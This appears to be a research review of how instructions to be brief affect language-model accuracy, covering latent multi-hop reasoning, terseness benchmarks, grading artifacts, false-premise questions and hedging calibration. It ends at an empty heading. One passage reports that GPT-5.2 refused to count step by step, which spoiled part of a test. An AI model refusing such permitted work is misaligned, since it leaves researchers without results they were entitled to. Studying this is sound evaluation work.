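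Early results were poor. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts so they could not have seen the combined answer before. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. They had the same number of layers in both cases, so having too few layers can't fully explain the failure. How a model learned the facts seems to matter too.

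*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested newer models on real but unrelated facts. When the models had to answer immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions right, and Claude Opus 4 got 17% and 5%. Adding meaningless filler text raised most of these scores. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. With reasoning allowed, Claude Opus 4.5 got about 97% of the whole set right, so missing facts don't explain the low scores. The Gemini figures are a little less certain because that model has no setting to turn reasoning off, and Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

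Two of Greenblatt's questions show how much a single extra step can lower a model's accuracy. Opus 4.5 was right 128 times out of 128 when asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The model can recall those two numbers in parallel. It was wrong 128 times out of 128 when asked to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The addition is easier in this question, but the model has to finish it before it can look up the element.

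The newest model in these tests is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens on any attempt. In one set of prompts, the model had to identify the inventor honoured by a city's airport, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions of the question described the city less and less directly.

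| How the prompt identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The author roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, and that Sol can manage two or three. The test was informal and used few prompts, but the gap between the models is too large to attribute to chance.

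It is less clear why Astra is so much better. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once before producing a token. The post's author suspects that looping helps more than the depth figure implies, because a second pass through the early layers gives the model another chance to recall a fact. OpenAI's explanation is that the model is simply more intelligent. Either way, models with similar limits on depth can differ greatly in how much reasoning they leave unwritten.

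### Mathematics answered at once

Greenblatt found in an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, that Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, another September post, reports that Astra solved 77% of 897 competition problems, though the two sets may not be identical. Astra scored 97% on GSM1k, a set of school word problems.

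Astra may have seen some of these problems in training. The multi-hop post describes an initial suspicion of this, which weakened when Astra also did well on newly invented questions.

The September post also estimates a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. For Astra without written reasoning, the researchers put this at 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary ones, with tasks lasting between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that it would fail them all. Without these, the estimate is 2.5 hours. If they instead leave out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly maxed out, it is about 9 minutes.

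The results are also uneven, which an average doesn't show. Astra solved 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are arithmetic grids that people often finish in minutes. The time a person needs also doesn't measure serial steps, because a model can do in parallel much of what a person does one piece at a time.

### How much the layers could take over

A model can have a high bound without using its depth for reasoning. Each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers repeats a small rescaling procedure many times, which adds about 12,200 to the model's depth by the newer count. But the procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and contains nothing the model learned, so it can't be doing hidden planning. The Qwen3 models that failed to track four rotations without a chain of thought also had far more depth than the task required.

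A low bound limits only the length of the longest chain. A shallow model can still recall many facts at once, compare many options, or recognise a familiar problem and produce its answer. In the September tests, Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups perfectly when the prompt supplied the information. That doesn't prove it took ten steps in a row, because a model could instead combine lookups in pairs.

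Removing a 1,000-token chain of thought makes the longest path the computation could take about a thousand times shorter, but few problems need 1,000 dependent steps. The effect on accuracy depends on how many such steps the problem has and how many the model can do in one pass. On GSM1k, written reasoning could add at most 3 points to Astra's score, because the model already gets 97% without it. On the competition problems, it could add at most 23. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5's score on the fact chains would fall from near-perfect to poor. Kurtulush's result, in which a 32-token limit ruined a 2024 model's accuracy on longer word problems, is therefore a bad guide to what the same limit would do to a model like Astra.

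Developers more often shorten reasoning than remove it. If a model writes down only every third result, each pass has to cover three steps. Astra may do this easily on familiar material, but on parity, three steps per pass was about the most that Amiri and colleagues' small models could learn.

Training can let a model leave more reasoning unwritten than an instruction to be brief can, because it can teach the model to do several written steps in one forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this doesn't change the number of layers in the model. A length penalty could therefore shorten the text without removing any computation, as long as the steps still fit within those layers.

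## Tests that ask for brevity on problems with a checkable answer

Most people who ask for a short answer still allow some working, so scores for models that had to answer immediately show the largest drop in accuracy that brevity could cause. To measure the usual drop, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a request for brevity and check only the final number, letter, or yes or no, so that missing caveats don't affect the score. If brevity removes computation, accuracy should fall only when the short answers leave out necessary steps.

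### Arithmetic and multiple choice at five levels of terseness

Popular "caveman" prompts tell a model to write without normal grammar to save money. In June 2026, Adeyemi and colleagues tested this idea in CAVEWOMAN, with eight models and 11,465 questions from five datasets. GSM8K questions require a number, and BoolQ questions require a yes or no. The other three datasets are multiple choice: ARC-Easy (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics, some at university level).

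The baseline instruction was to reason step by step in full sentences. A telegraphic level banned function words such as "the", "of" and "and". A keyword level allowed only nouns, main verbs, numbers and symbols, and a stricter level banned verbs too. All of these instructions asked for each step of the reasoning. The last level limited the whole response to 15 tokens and recommended giving only the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three commercial models.

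| Instruction | GSM8K, GPT-4o | GSM8K, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GSM8K, GPT-5.4 | ARC-Easy, GPT-4o | ARC-Easy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ARC-Easy, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 91.5 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| No function words | 95.6 | 97.4 | 96.3 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| Nouns, verbs and numbers | 93.4 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| No verbs | 88.9 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
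| At most 15 tokens | 57.5 | 38.5 | 69.2 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 |

On GSM8K, removing most of the grammar made little difference to these models. Accuracy fell sharply only under the 15-token limit, which left almost no room for steps. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell even further, from 95.1% to 12.7%. On ARC-Easy, the same limit barely lowered accuracy for the three models in the table. All four commercial models did slightly better on BoolQ with the limit than with full sentences, and none lost more than 2.6 points on CommonsenseQA.

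The multiple-choice format did not itself protect the models. MMLU-STEM includes mathematics and physics questions that need calculation. Between the telegraphic level and the 15-token limit, accuracy on it fell from 93.2% to 82.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 92.7% to 81.2% for Sonnet 4.6. (The full-sentence scores are a poor baseline on this dataset, because the marking program could not read many of the longer answers.)

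Smaller models lost more accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on GSM8K fell from 82.4% to 72.3% at the telegraphic level and 46.9% at the keyword level, although both instructions called for every step. The model may have skipped steps anyway, or reasoned less well in the unusual style.

On ARC-Easy, Haiku 4.5 fell from 96.9% to 48.9% when it had to avoid verbs, but scored 95.2% under the 15-token limit. It could evidently answer these questions with no written working, so lost computation can't explain the drop. Avoiding verbs must have either caused mistakes or stopped the marking program from finding the answers.

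### What the missing text contained

Adeyemi and colleagues also compared each terse response with the same model's full-length response to the question. They counted the two as matching only if a small language model classified each as entailing the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. Across the six models that the researchers did not class as reasoning models, 51.9% of telegraphic responses were correct but did not match the full-length version.

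This doesn't mean that half of the short answers left out a caveat. In the researchers' printed example, the question is whether a Harry Potter attraction is a roller coaster. The full response quotes a passage calling it an indoor steel roller coaster and concludes yes. The telegraphic response is just "Yes", which is correct but can't entail what the passage says. The missing text is explanation, which the model didn't need to write to get the answer right.

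The differences between datasets suggest that this example is typical. Averaged over all eight models, 34.6% of telegraphic responses on GSM8K failed to match the full version, compared with 61.9% on BoolQ and about 70% on ARC-Easy and MMLU-STEM. The models apparently kept more of their text where they needed the steps. Caveats were probably rare in both versions, since the questions had short, definite answers and the baseline instruction was to reason, not to be cautious. These are inferences, because nobody sorted the missing text into reasoning, explanation and caveats.

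The 51.9% figure is also hard to interpret because the researchers did not measure how often two full-length responses to the same question would fail to match. When they cut each full response to the length of the terse one, the rate rose to 80.4%, which they take as evidence that length does not explain the mismatch. But cutting a step-by-step solution short usually removes its conclusion, so the rate would probably have risen in any case. They say that the result concerns surface text and that they make no claim about content.

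### Gains on problems chosen for their failures

CAVEWOMAN found that brevity produced small gains at best on GSM8K. The 26-point gain that Hakim reported in April 2026 therefore needs an explanation, especially because both studies used the same five datasets.

That gain is for the 115 of 1,485 problems (7.7%) on which small models had beaten large ones when Hakim ran 31 models with ordinary prompts. Hakim then gave those problems to three small and four large models under three conditions. The control condition used the ordinary prompt again. In the brief condition, Hakim asked for under 50 words on arithmetic, up to 10 words on BoolQ, and a letter with a one-sentence explanation on multiple choice. In the answer-only condition, Hakim told the models to give no explanation.

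| Condition | Large models, % correct | Small models, % correct | Median tokens, large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40.2 | 84.4 | 197 |
| Brief | 66.5 | 81.3 | 78 |
| Answer only | 61.7 | 69.5 | 57 |

Hakim attributes the gain to large models overthinking and abandoning correct answers. The way the problems were selected is a simpler explanation for at least part of it. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems with either of two prompts, and the problems it fails with one are unrelated to those it fails with the other. If you keep only the problems it failed with prompt A, its score with prompt A is zero, but it will solve about 80% of them with prompt B. That looks like a gain of 80 points, although neither prompt is better. In practice, models repeat some of their mistakes across prompts, so the false gain would be smaller but not zero.

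Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Regression to the mean continues to confuse people* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses a letter that makes the same objection to a published evaluation of a health programme. Hakim's control condition does not solve the problem. It used the same prompt as the selection round, and the models always chose their most probable next token, so it would largely have reproduced the failures for which Hakim had picked the problems. A neutral rewording of the prompt that did not mention length would have been a better control. Regression to the mean may also have lowered the small models' scores, since Hakim kept problems on which they had done well.

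The choice of models increased the effect. The four large models trailed the small ones by 44.2 points on these problems, compared with 28.4 points in the full group of 31 models. Hakim therefore describes the reduction in the gap as an upper bound.

On multiple-choice questions, the brief and answer-only prompts also asked for a letter, while the control prompt did not. The marking program counted any response without a recognisable answer as wrong, so a large model that described the right option in words could have been marked wrong. Hakim checked 200 random responses and found that the program had read 98.5% correctly. But the selected problems were not a random sample, and misread answers would tend to be concentrated among the problems that large models seemed to fail.

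The BoolQ results hint at how much this matters. The control prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the gap between large and small models did not shrink in the brief condition (it went from 23.5 to 24.3 points). The brief prompt also asked for a reason, so it allowed more text than the control prompt and hardly tested brevity. Hakim instead suggests that the gap persisted because these questions need longer reasoning about the passage.

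On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, the large models overtook the small ones in the brief condition, but those results come from 13 and 11 problems, respectively. Hakim did not test brevity on the remaining 1,370 problems. The study shows that changing the prompt can fix many of these particular failures, but it does not estimate how brevity affects accuracy overall.

### How many tokens a problem needs

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tested 31 prompts on mathematics problems. Some limited the number of words or steps, while others asked for bullet points, bad grammar or no spaces. For most questions, a model was usually right when it wrote more than a certain number of tokens and wrong when it wrote fewer. The researchers call this threshold the question's token complexity. For one competition problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53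 tokens, and only two of the 31 prompts broke the pattern.

Across the datasets, the best threshold for each question correctly sorted between about 90% and 97% of the results. These percentages are less impressive because many of the questions were easy enough to solve with almost any prompt. If a model solves a question with 30 of the 31 prompts, a threshold of zero already sorts 30 of the 31 results correctly.

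On GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 97.0% accuracy with ordinary step-by-step reasoning of about 200 tokens. When it wrote only numbers and equations, it got 96.0% in 66 tokens, and when it gave only the answer, it got 67.8% in 7. The instruction "be concise" shortened responses by between 14% and 32%, and it never lowered accuracy by more than 2.6 points in the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

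The researchers conclude that length matters far more than what the text consists of, but some of their own results don't fit this. When GPT-4o mini had to abbreviate its words, it wrote 121 tokens per GSM8K problem and got 72.8% right. When it could use only numbers and equations, it wrote 77 tokens and got 92.0% right. But on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the numbers-only style cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 74.8% to 63.8%. Verbal reasoning may matter more in harder problems, or the model may have skipped steps that it couldn't easily write as equations.

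*Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) reports a similar decline on problems from a mathematics contest. Accuracy was 69.4% with no limit, 61.9% with a budget of 400 tokens, 51.1% with 180 and 41.9% with 100. In the contest's two-person speed section, it fell from 57.4% with 400 tokens to 22.9% with 100. Accuracy on the whole contest fell gradually, as one would expect if different problems required different minimum numbers of tokens.

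The threshold depends on the model as well as the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K, but the average threshold was about 18 tokens for Sonnet and 42 for Haiku. For a model that can solve a problem in one forward pass, the threshold would be close to zero. Some tasks need no written steps even when the input gets longer. Tomlinson and colleagues tested models on easy tasks such as finding the largest number in a list. Accuracy was nearly perfect without reasoning, and longer lists did not lead to longer reasoning.

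When not asked to be brief, models often keep reasoning long after they need to. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) estimates that models in thinking mode had settled on their answers after about a quarter of their reasoning, and models without it after 39–48%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, stopping thinking models early raised their accuracy from 64.6% to 78.2%. A mild request for brevity may reduce accuracy so little because it mostly removes text that comes after the model has worked out its answer.

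### Other reasons a score can change

A short answer is easier for a marking program to read. In CAVEWOMAN, Gemma-4-E4B appeared to improve from 36.5% to 71.9% on MMLU-STEM when it switched to the telegraphic style. But the program could find an answer in only 49% of the full-length responses, compared with 88% of the telegraphic ones. Among the responses it could read, accuracy was about 74% for the full-length style and 82% for the telegraphic style, so most of the apparent gain disappears. The program may have failed to find answers in full-length responses because their reasoning reached a 400-token cap before the final answer.

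Answers that the marking program can't read make brevity look better than it is, so they can't explain the large losses on arithmetic. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tested a text-diffusion model on GSM8K questions under two instructions. One asked for only the final answer in a fixed form of words, and the other asked the model to end its response with the same form of words but did not mention reasoning. The marking program could read every answer under both instructions. Accuracy was 45.7% when the model gave only the answer, with a median of 4 tokens, and 77.7% when the rest of its response was unrestricted, with a median of 277 tokens.

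A model may also ignore the instruction. Lee and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to give only the final answer on GSM8K, and it got 88.6% right, far more than the other models. But it wrote 98 tokens on average, which is enough for several steps of working. *SEER* (2025) found that asking reasoning models to be concise on coding tasks usually shortened their reasoning only slightly, and by amounts that varied between models. If accuracy stays the same in such a test, it may be because the model wrote nearly as much as before.

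Private reasoning hides this kind of non-compliance. On BoolQ, GPT-5.4's visible full-sentence responses averaged about 56 tokens, but Adeyemi and colleagues calculate from the bill that the model produced about 198. The telegraphic instruction shortened only the visible part. GPT-5.4's steady scores on GSM8K through the first four levels therefore tell us little about how much computation it needed. (The researchers list the model's endpoint as gpt-5-2025-08-07, so it may actually have been GPT-5.)

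GPT-5.4 still lost 28 points on GSM8K under the 15-token limit, which is harder to explain. The researchers also imposed a hard cap of 20 output tokens at this level, which may have restricted the model's private reasoning too. If it had reasoned privately as usual, the lost-computation explanation would predict little or no drop. The result therefore doesn't clearly support or undermine either explanation.

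A hard cap on tokens can cut a model off before it answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes its reasoning before its answer, and both count towards the cap. With a cap of 20 tokens, it ran out before starting its answer and scored 0.1% on BoolQ, where random guessing would give about half. A score far below chance on yes-or-no questions is a good sign of truncation. Kimi-K2.6 returned no visible text on at least 99% of questions even at the telegraphic level, where the cap was 300 tokens, and the researchers left it out of their totals.

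Refusals cause a similar problem, because a grading program that looks for a number or letter marks them as errors. GPT-5.2 refused to count step by step, which spoiled part of the test by Tomlinson and colleagues. Asking a model to be brief might make it refuse more often, but the one study that measured something close to this found little change.

In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) added a reminder to give "a concise, precise response without unnecessary elaboration" to 100 ordinary requests from conversations with chat assistants. Nine models each answered every request four times with the reminder and four times without it. Another language model judged whether each response answered the request fully, partly or not at all.

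| Model | Full answers without reminder | Full answers with reminder | Mean tokens without reminder | Mean tokens with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.2% | 94.2% | 1,933 | 1,365 |
| Claude Sonnet | 90.2% | 76.8% | 310 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 54.8% | 647 | 51 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 85.8% | 45.5% | 1,301 | 152 |

Almost all of the loss came from full answers turning into partial ones. The share of responses that did not answer at all rose by less than two points for every model, so refusals can't explain the fall. Feiglin and colleagues think the reminder mainly trimmed supporting detail. This is plausible, but their scale does not separate missing details from missing caveats or mistakes, so we can't use it to tell whether the models lost computation or only caveats. GPT-5 may have done well because of its private reasoning or because it still wrote so much.

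### How well lost computation fits the results

The contrast between arithmetic and recall appears in several studies with different models and prompts. Across the three models Kurtulush tested, written reasoning added an average of about 60 points on both GSM8K and a set of competition problems, but only a few points on multiple choice. In *PaceReasoner* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 79.4% on CommonsenseQA with its thinking mode off, but only 21.1% on GSM8K. Lost computation would produce this pattern, while unreadable answers or a general dislike of short responses would not.

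Part of Qwen3-8B's loss on arithmetic came from its training, however, rather than from a limit set by its number of layers. PaceReasoner reports that a model of the same size, trained to answer briefly, reached 46.0% on GSM8K. The same study found that long reasoning changed accuracy by less than 5 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that one might expect to need several steps. Brief answers scored only about 37% there, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so the models may have lacked the knowledge to benefit from more reasoning.

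Programming fits the pattern less well. Asking for reasoning before the code changed the HumanEval scores of Kurtulush's three models by −28.7, +9.1 and +23.2 points. A program is a long text with intermediate results in it, so a model that goes straight to the code still has many tokens in which to compute.

How much accuracy falls depends heavily on how strict the instruction is. "Be concise" had almost no effect on accuracy in the tests by Lee and colleagues, and even a ban on function words did little harm to the stronger models in CAVEWOMAN. Accuracy fell sharply only when the limit left no room for the steps. The newest models would probably lose far less, since GPT-6 Astra hardly needs written steps on problems like those in GSM8K. Testing them this way would therefore require problems that take more steps.

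These experiments are therefore good evidence that extreme brevity removes computation on multi-step problems. They provide almost no evidence about how often brevity removes a necessary caveat. Measuring that requires questions whose short answers are misleading, such as the questions with false premises in the Phare benchmark.

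## Tests on misleading and uncertain questions

The Phare benchmark from Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, includes questions about events that never happened. A good reply has to correct the false premise. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) put these questions to 17 models without private reasoning, with and without an instruction to be brief.

### Questions built from satire

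The researchers collected articles from satirical websites such as The Onion and Le Gorafi, along with ironic forum posts, and generated questions in English, French and Spanish that treat the invented events as real. One question is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a French party, wins the elections. In the printed example of a bad reply, the model names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between Emmanuel Macron and Giorgia Meloni.

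Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judge each reply by majority vote, using the satirical answer and a note explaining the joke. Some questions assume something false, such as one asking for the name of the first dog to become US president. A reply to one of these passes if it denies the event or just denies knowledge of it. Other questions are reasonable, and only the satirical answer is false. One asks for the second most common cause of death in the US, and the satirical answer is yoga. Any reply to these questions passes unless it repeats the joke as fact, so a reply naming the wrong disease would pass.

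The score therefore measures resistance to satire rather than general accuracy. The three judges were also among the 17 models tested, though people checked their verdicts on a sample of 100 replies.

### What the instruction to be brief did

The neutral prompts either gave no instruction or told the model to answer the user's questions. The concise prompts asked for an answer "in a concise manner", "in a few words", "briefly" or "in a short manner", but set no word limit. They lowered scores by up to 20%, and the effect was statistically significant for 11 of the 17 models.

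| Developer | Significant effect | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Mistral | Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1 | |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 (0324) | DeepSeek V3 |
| xAI | Grok 2 | |
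| Alibaba | | Qwen 2.5 Max |

Press reports said that Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 84% to 64% and GPT-4o from 74% to 63%. Le Jeune and colleagues give only the largest drop in their text, but their statistics can be used to roughly check the press figures. Each model answered about 440 questions under each kind of prompt. At that sample size, a 20-point drop would give a p-value that rounds to zero, which matches the published value for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For GPT-4o, the published p-value implies a drop of about 9 points, slightly less than the 11 reported in the press. The press figures are therefore about the right size, but I would not rely on them to the exact percentage point.

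The concise group had 446 questions and the neutral group 430, so the two sets weren't identical, and harder questions in one group might explain some of the gap. But harder questions would have affected every model, and six models showed no significant change.

These are old models. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) describes a second edition that added models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which resisted hallucination (making things up) little or no better than models from 18 months earlier. Berenstein doesn't report a comparison of concise and neutral prompts, so the 2025 result on brevity still covers only models that answered without private reasoning. Giskard now lists about 6,000 private and 2,800 public samples for hallucination, which would be plenty to repeat the test on current models.

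### Does a rebuttal need room?

Dora attributes the drop partly to the space a rebuttal needs and partly to the risk that a model will seem unhelpful if it rejects a question in a few words.

Phare's scoring rules count against the first reason. The answer "I know of no such plan" would pass, and it is short enough to satisfy an instruction to answer in a few words. The invented story about Italy is several times as long. A thorough rebuttal would need more room, since it might explain where the story came from and what is true instead, but Phare doesn't require one.

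The worry about seeming unhelpful is more plausible. A question that begins "Which country" calls for a country's name, and a request for a few words may make the name alone look like the expected reply.

A general eagerness to agree with users doesn't seem to explain the effect of brevity. Phare tests this eagerness separately, with users who state false or controversial claims with varying confidence. Models were up to 15% worse at rejecting claims that users stated confidently ("I firmly believe that...") than claims they raised tentatively, and the difference was significant for 10 of the 17 models. But these were often not the models that brevity affected. All three Claude models did significantly worse under concise prompts, but the user's confidence didn't significantly affect any of them. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max showed the opposite pattern. The two tests used different questions,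 so this comparison is loose.

Lost computation could also contribute. A model that opens with "Italy" has committed to its answer almost at once. A model allowed a longer answer might begin with the background to the elections, and that text could help it detect that it has no record of any such plan. Phare's results can't rule this out, because none of the 17 models could reason privately before answering.

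In the second edition, reasoning models did better than others when a user stated a false claim outright, but Berenstein found no statistical advantage for them on leading questions and subtle false premises. This is some indirect evidence that errors on those questions don't come mainly from a shortage of computation, because private reasoning should have helped if they did. However, the models also differed in their training, and nobody varied the amount of reasoning while holding the model fixed.

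Phare also doesn't fit the lost-caveat explanation exactly. When a question has a false premise, the correction is the core answer, so a model that replaces "no such plan exists" with "Italy" has changed its answer. The model may still know the premise is false, since it rejects more of these premises under a neutral prompt.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping the request for a few words but adding that the model may reject the question. If models then rejected as many false premises as they do under neutral prompts, the request for brevity had only discouraged a reply they could already give. If they still invented answers, they probably needed the extra tokens to detect the false premise. Le Jeune and colleagues did not test such a prompt.

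### How the same knowledge earns different scores

On uncertain questions, a model's score can change even when its best answers don't. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of the 100 questions on a test, and its best guesses are right on 10 of the other 30. It hedges on those 30 when its replies are long, but states the same guesses without hedging when its replies are short.

| What the grader counts | Hedged on 30 | All stated flatly |
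|---|---|---|
| Best guesses that are right | 80 | 80 |
| False statements made without a hedge | 0 | 20 |
| Right answers, with a hedge counting as no answer | 70 | 80 |
| Right minus wrong, with a hedge counting as no answer | 70 | 60 |

The grader alone determines whether shortening the answers leaves the score unchanged, adds 20 errors, raises the score by 10 points or lowers it by 10 points. The model's knowledge and computation are the same in every case.

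Many tests use something like the third row. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most mainstream evaluations reward guessing and penalise expressions of uncertainty. In this example, guessing on the 30 doubtful questions adds 10 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Most tests deduct nothing for wrong answers, so these guesses would raise a model's score. They would lower it only if the test deducted more than half a point for each wrong answer.

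Hedged replies also let the reader see which answers need checking. Seventy are safe to use, but only a third of the other 30 are right. With flat replies, the reader knows at best that a fifth of the 100 answers are wrong, but not which ones. The reader loses this information even though no reasoning step has been removed.

If a grader doesn't count hedged answers as errors, a model could add "this may be wrong" to all 100 answers and score no errors, without helping the reader know which ones to doubt. A fair test has to check whether the model hedges the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

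### Fitting a hedge into one sentence

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, ran such a test on three small open models. The prompts asked short factual questions, like who directed a certain film, and requested answers of at most one sentence.

To estimate how confident a model was in an answer, the researchers asked it the same question many times and counted how often its other replies did not contradict that answer. Another language model judged how certain the wording sounded, using research on how people interpret phrases such as "likely". The score for each answer is 1 minus the gap between the model's confidence and the certainty of its wording. Suppose a model names a director, but only 35% of its other replies agree. If it states the name without a caveat, the wording sounds 100% certain, so the gap is 0.65 and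 the score is 0.35. If it says the name is "somewhat doubtful", which corresponds to 30–40%, the gap is close to 0 and the score is close to 1.

The researchers then averaged across levels of confidence, so that a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores about 0.5. OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 with the plain one-sentence prompt and only 0.58 when explicitly asked to hedge if uncertain. After training on its own answers with suitable hedges added, it scored 0.78. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the original model named Bruce Beresford without qualification, while the retrained model wrote that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director.

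So a useful hedge can fit into one sentence, and brevity doesn't force caveats out, at least when a few words are enough to express the doubt. The original model didn't reliably match its wording to its confidence, and an instruction alone barely changed that.

The retraining had little effect on the model's answers. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points on three sets of questions, and the spread of answers hardly changed. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that put the hedge in a separate phrase after the answer, such as "It is unlikely", and it scored 0.73. Because that hedge comes after the answer, this improvement in honesty did not come from extra computation.

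The study doesn't show how many hedges brevity removes in ordinary use, because every prompt asked for a short answer. One retrained model's output described its own answer as impossible or almost impossible 54% of the time. This may have fairly reflected the model's confidence, since it got only about a fifth of these questions right, but most readers would prefer "I don't know". Hedges that match a model's confidence also don't help when the model is confidently wrong.

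Language models can struggle to choose the right hedge even when space isn't limited. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of numerical predictions and asked them to pick phrases from fixed lists. One list ran from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another described how firm the prediction was. The models usually picked the same phrase for the same numbers, but stronger phrases did not reliably go with larger numbers. They did worst at describing how firm a prediction was. Giving them the summary statistics didn't solve the problem, so faulty arithmetic can't be the main cause. Most of the nine models were small, and choosing a phrase for someone else's prediction differs from judging your own answer. Still, a developer who leaves room for a caveat can't assume it will be accurate.

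### Telling a model to hedge everything

If short answers lose caveats, a developer might add an instruction to hedge. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with 40 requests, including ones to explain how vaccines work and to compare energy sources. They told the models to avoid "definitive or absolute claims" and to use words such as "may" and "might" instead of stating facts directly, but set no limit on length or detail.

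GPT-4o compared each hedged response with an ordinary one and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. The ratings for hedged responses were 26.4% lower for Llama and 26.8% lower for Qwen, and GPT-4o rated the ordinary response higher in at least 95% of pairs. These ratings did not measure accuracy, so a hedged response might cover less and still be more accurate.

The instruction also called for hedging even on well-understood topics like photosynthesis and encryption, where writing that plants "may" use sunlight adds no useful information. This is like hedging on every question in the 100-question example. The experiment shows that blanket hedging can reduce content, but not how much a single well-placed caveat would reduce it.

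It is more useful as evidence of how sensitive models are to instructions about style. When the researchers told Qwen not to open with phrases such as "Certainly!", its average response shrank from 448 words to 113 and its rating for coverage fell by 40%. Banning commas had similar effects. Ten human evaluators confirmed the losses from bans on punctuation and words, and their ratings for factual correctness fell by between 6% and 22%, depending on the model. (They did not rate the responses to the hedging instruction.)

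The models could have written more under these bans. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let a model answer freely and then rewrite its answer without commas or without the word "the", the rewrites kept 59% to 96% of the original length. When the ban was in the original prompt, responses were 13% to 52% as long as the unrestricted answers. The researchers conclude that a ban in the prompt leads the models to produce a less detailed kind of response from the start. They could predict much of the variation in response length from the model's internal state before it wrote the first token.

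A prompt that asks for brevity may similarly switch a model to a style of answer that rarely includes corrections, even when there is room for one. If so, letting the model write a full answer and then shortening it should preserve more corrections than asking for a short answer from the start. Phare's questions would be a good test of this, but the rewriting experiment covered only bans on commas and on a common word, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

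### Whether longer answers contain more false claims

A longer answer has more room for mistakes as well as corrections. At the error rates Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-4o's biographies, a 500-word biography would contain between eight and nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one, if the number of claims grows in proportion to length. A length limit can therefore make a factual answer more reliable even when it removes some caveats.

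Responses of about the same length can differ greatly in accuracy, so a model can make fewer errors without writing less. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) held response length almost constant and switched to a less risky way of picking tokens partway through each response. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 13 to 33 percentage points across six settings, while the number of claims changed by less than 10%. These reductions are upper bounds, because the researchers chose the best version of the method for each setting after seeing the results.

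Brevity can improve biographies and still harm replies to Phare's questions, because a biography of a real person starts from a true premise. A reply about an invented agreement goes wrong in its first few words, so shortening it keeps the error and removes the chance to point out that the agreement doesn't exist.

### How readers respond to length and hedging

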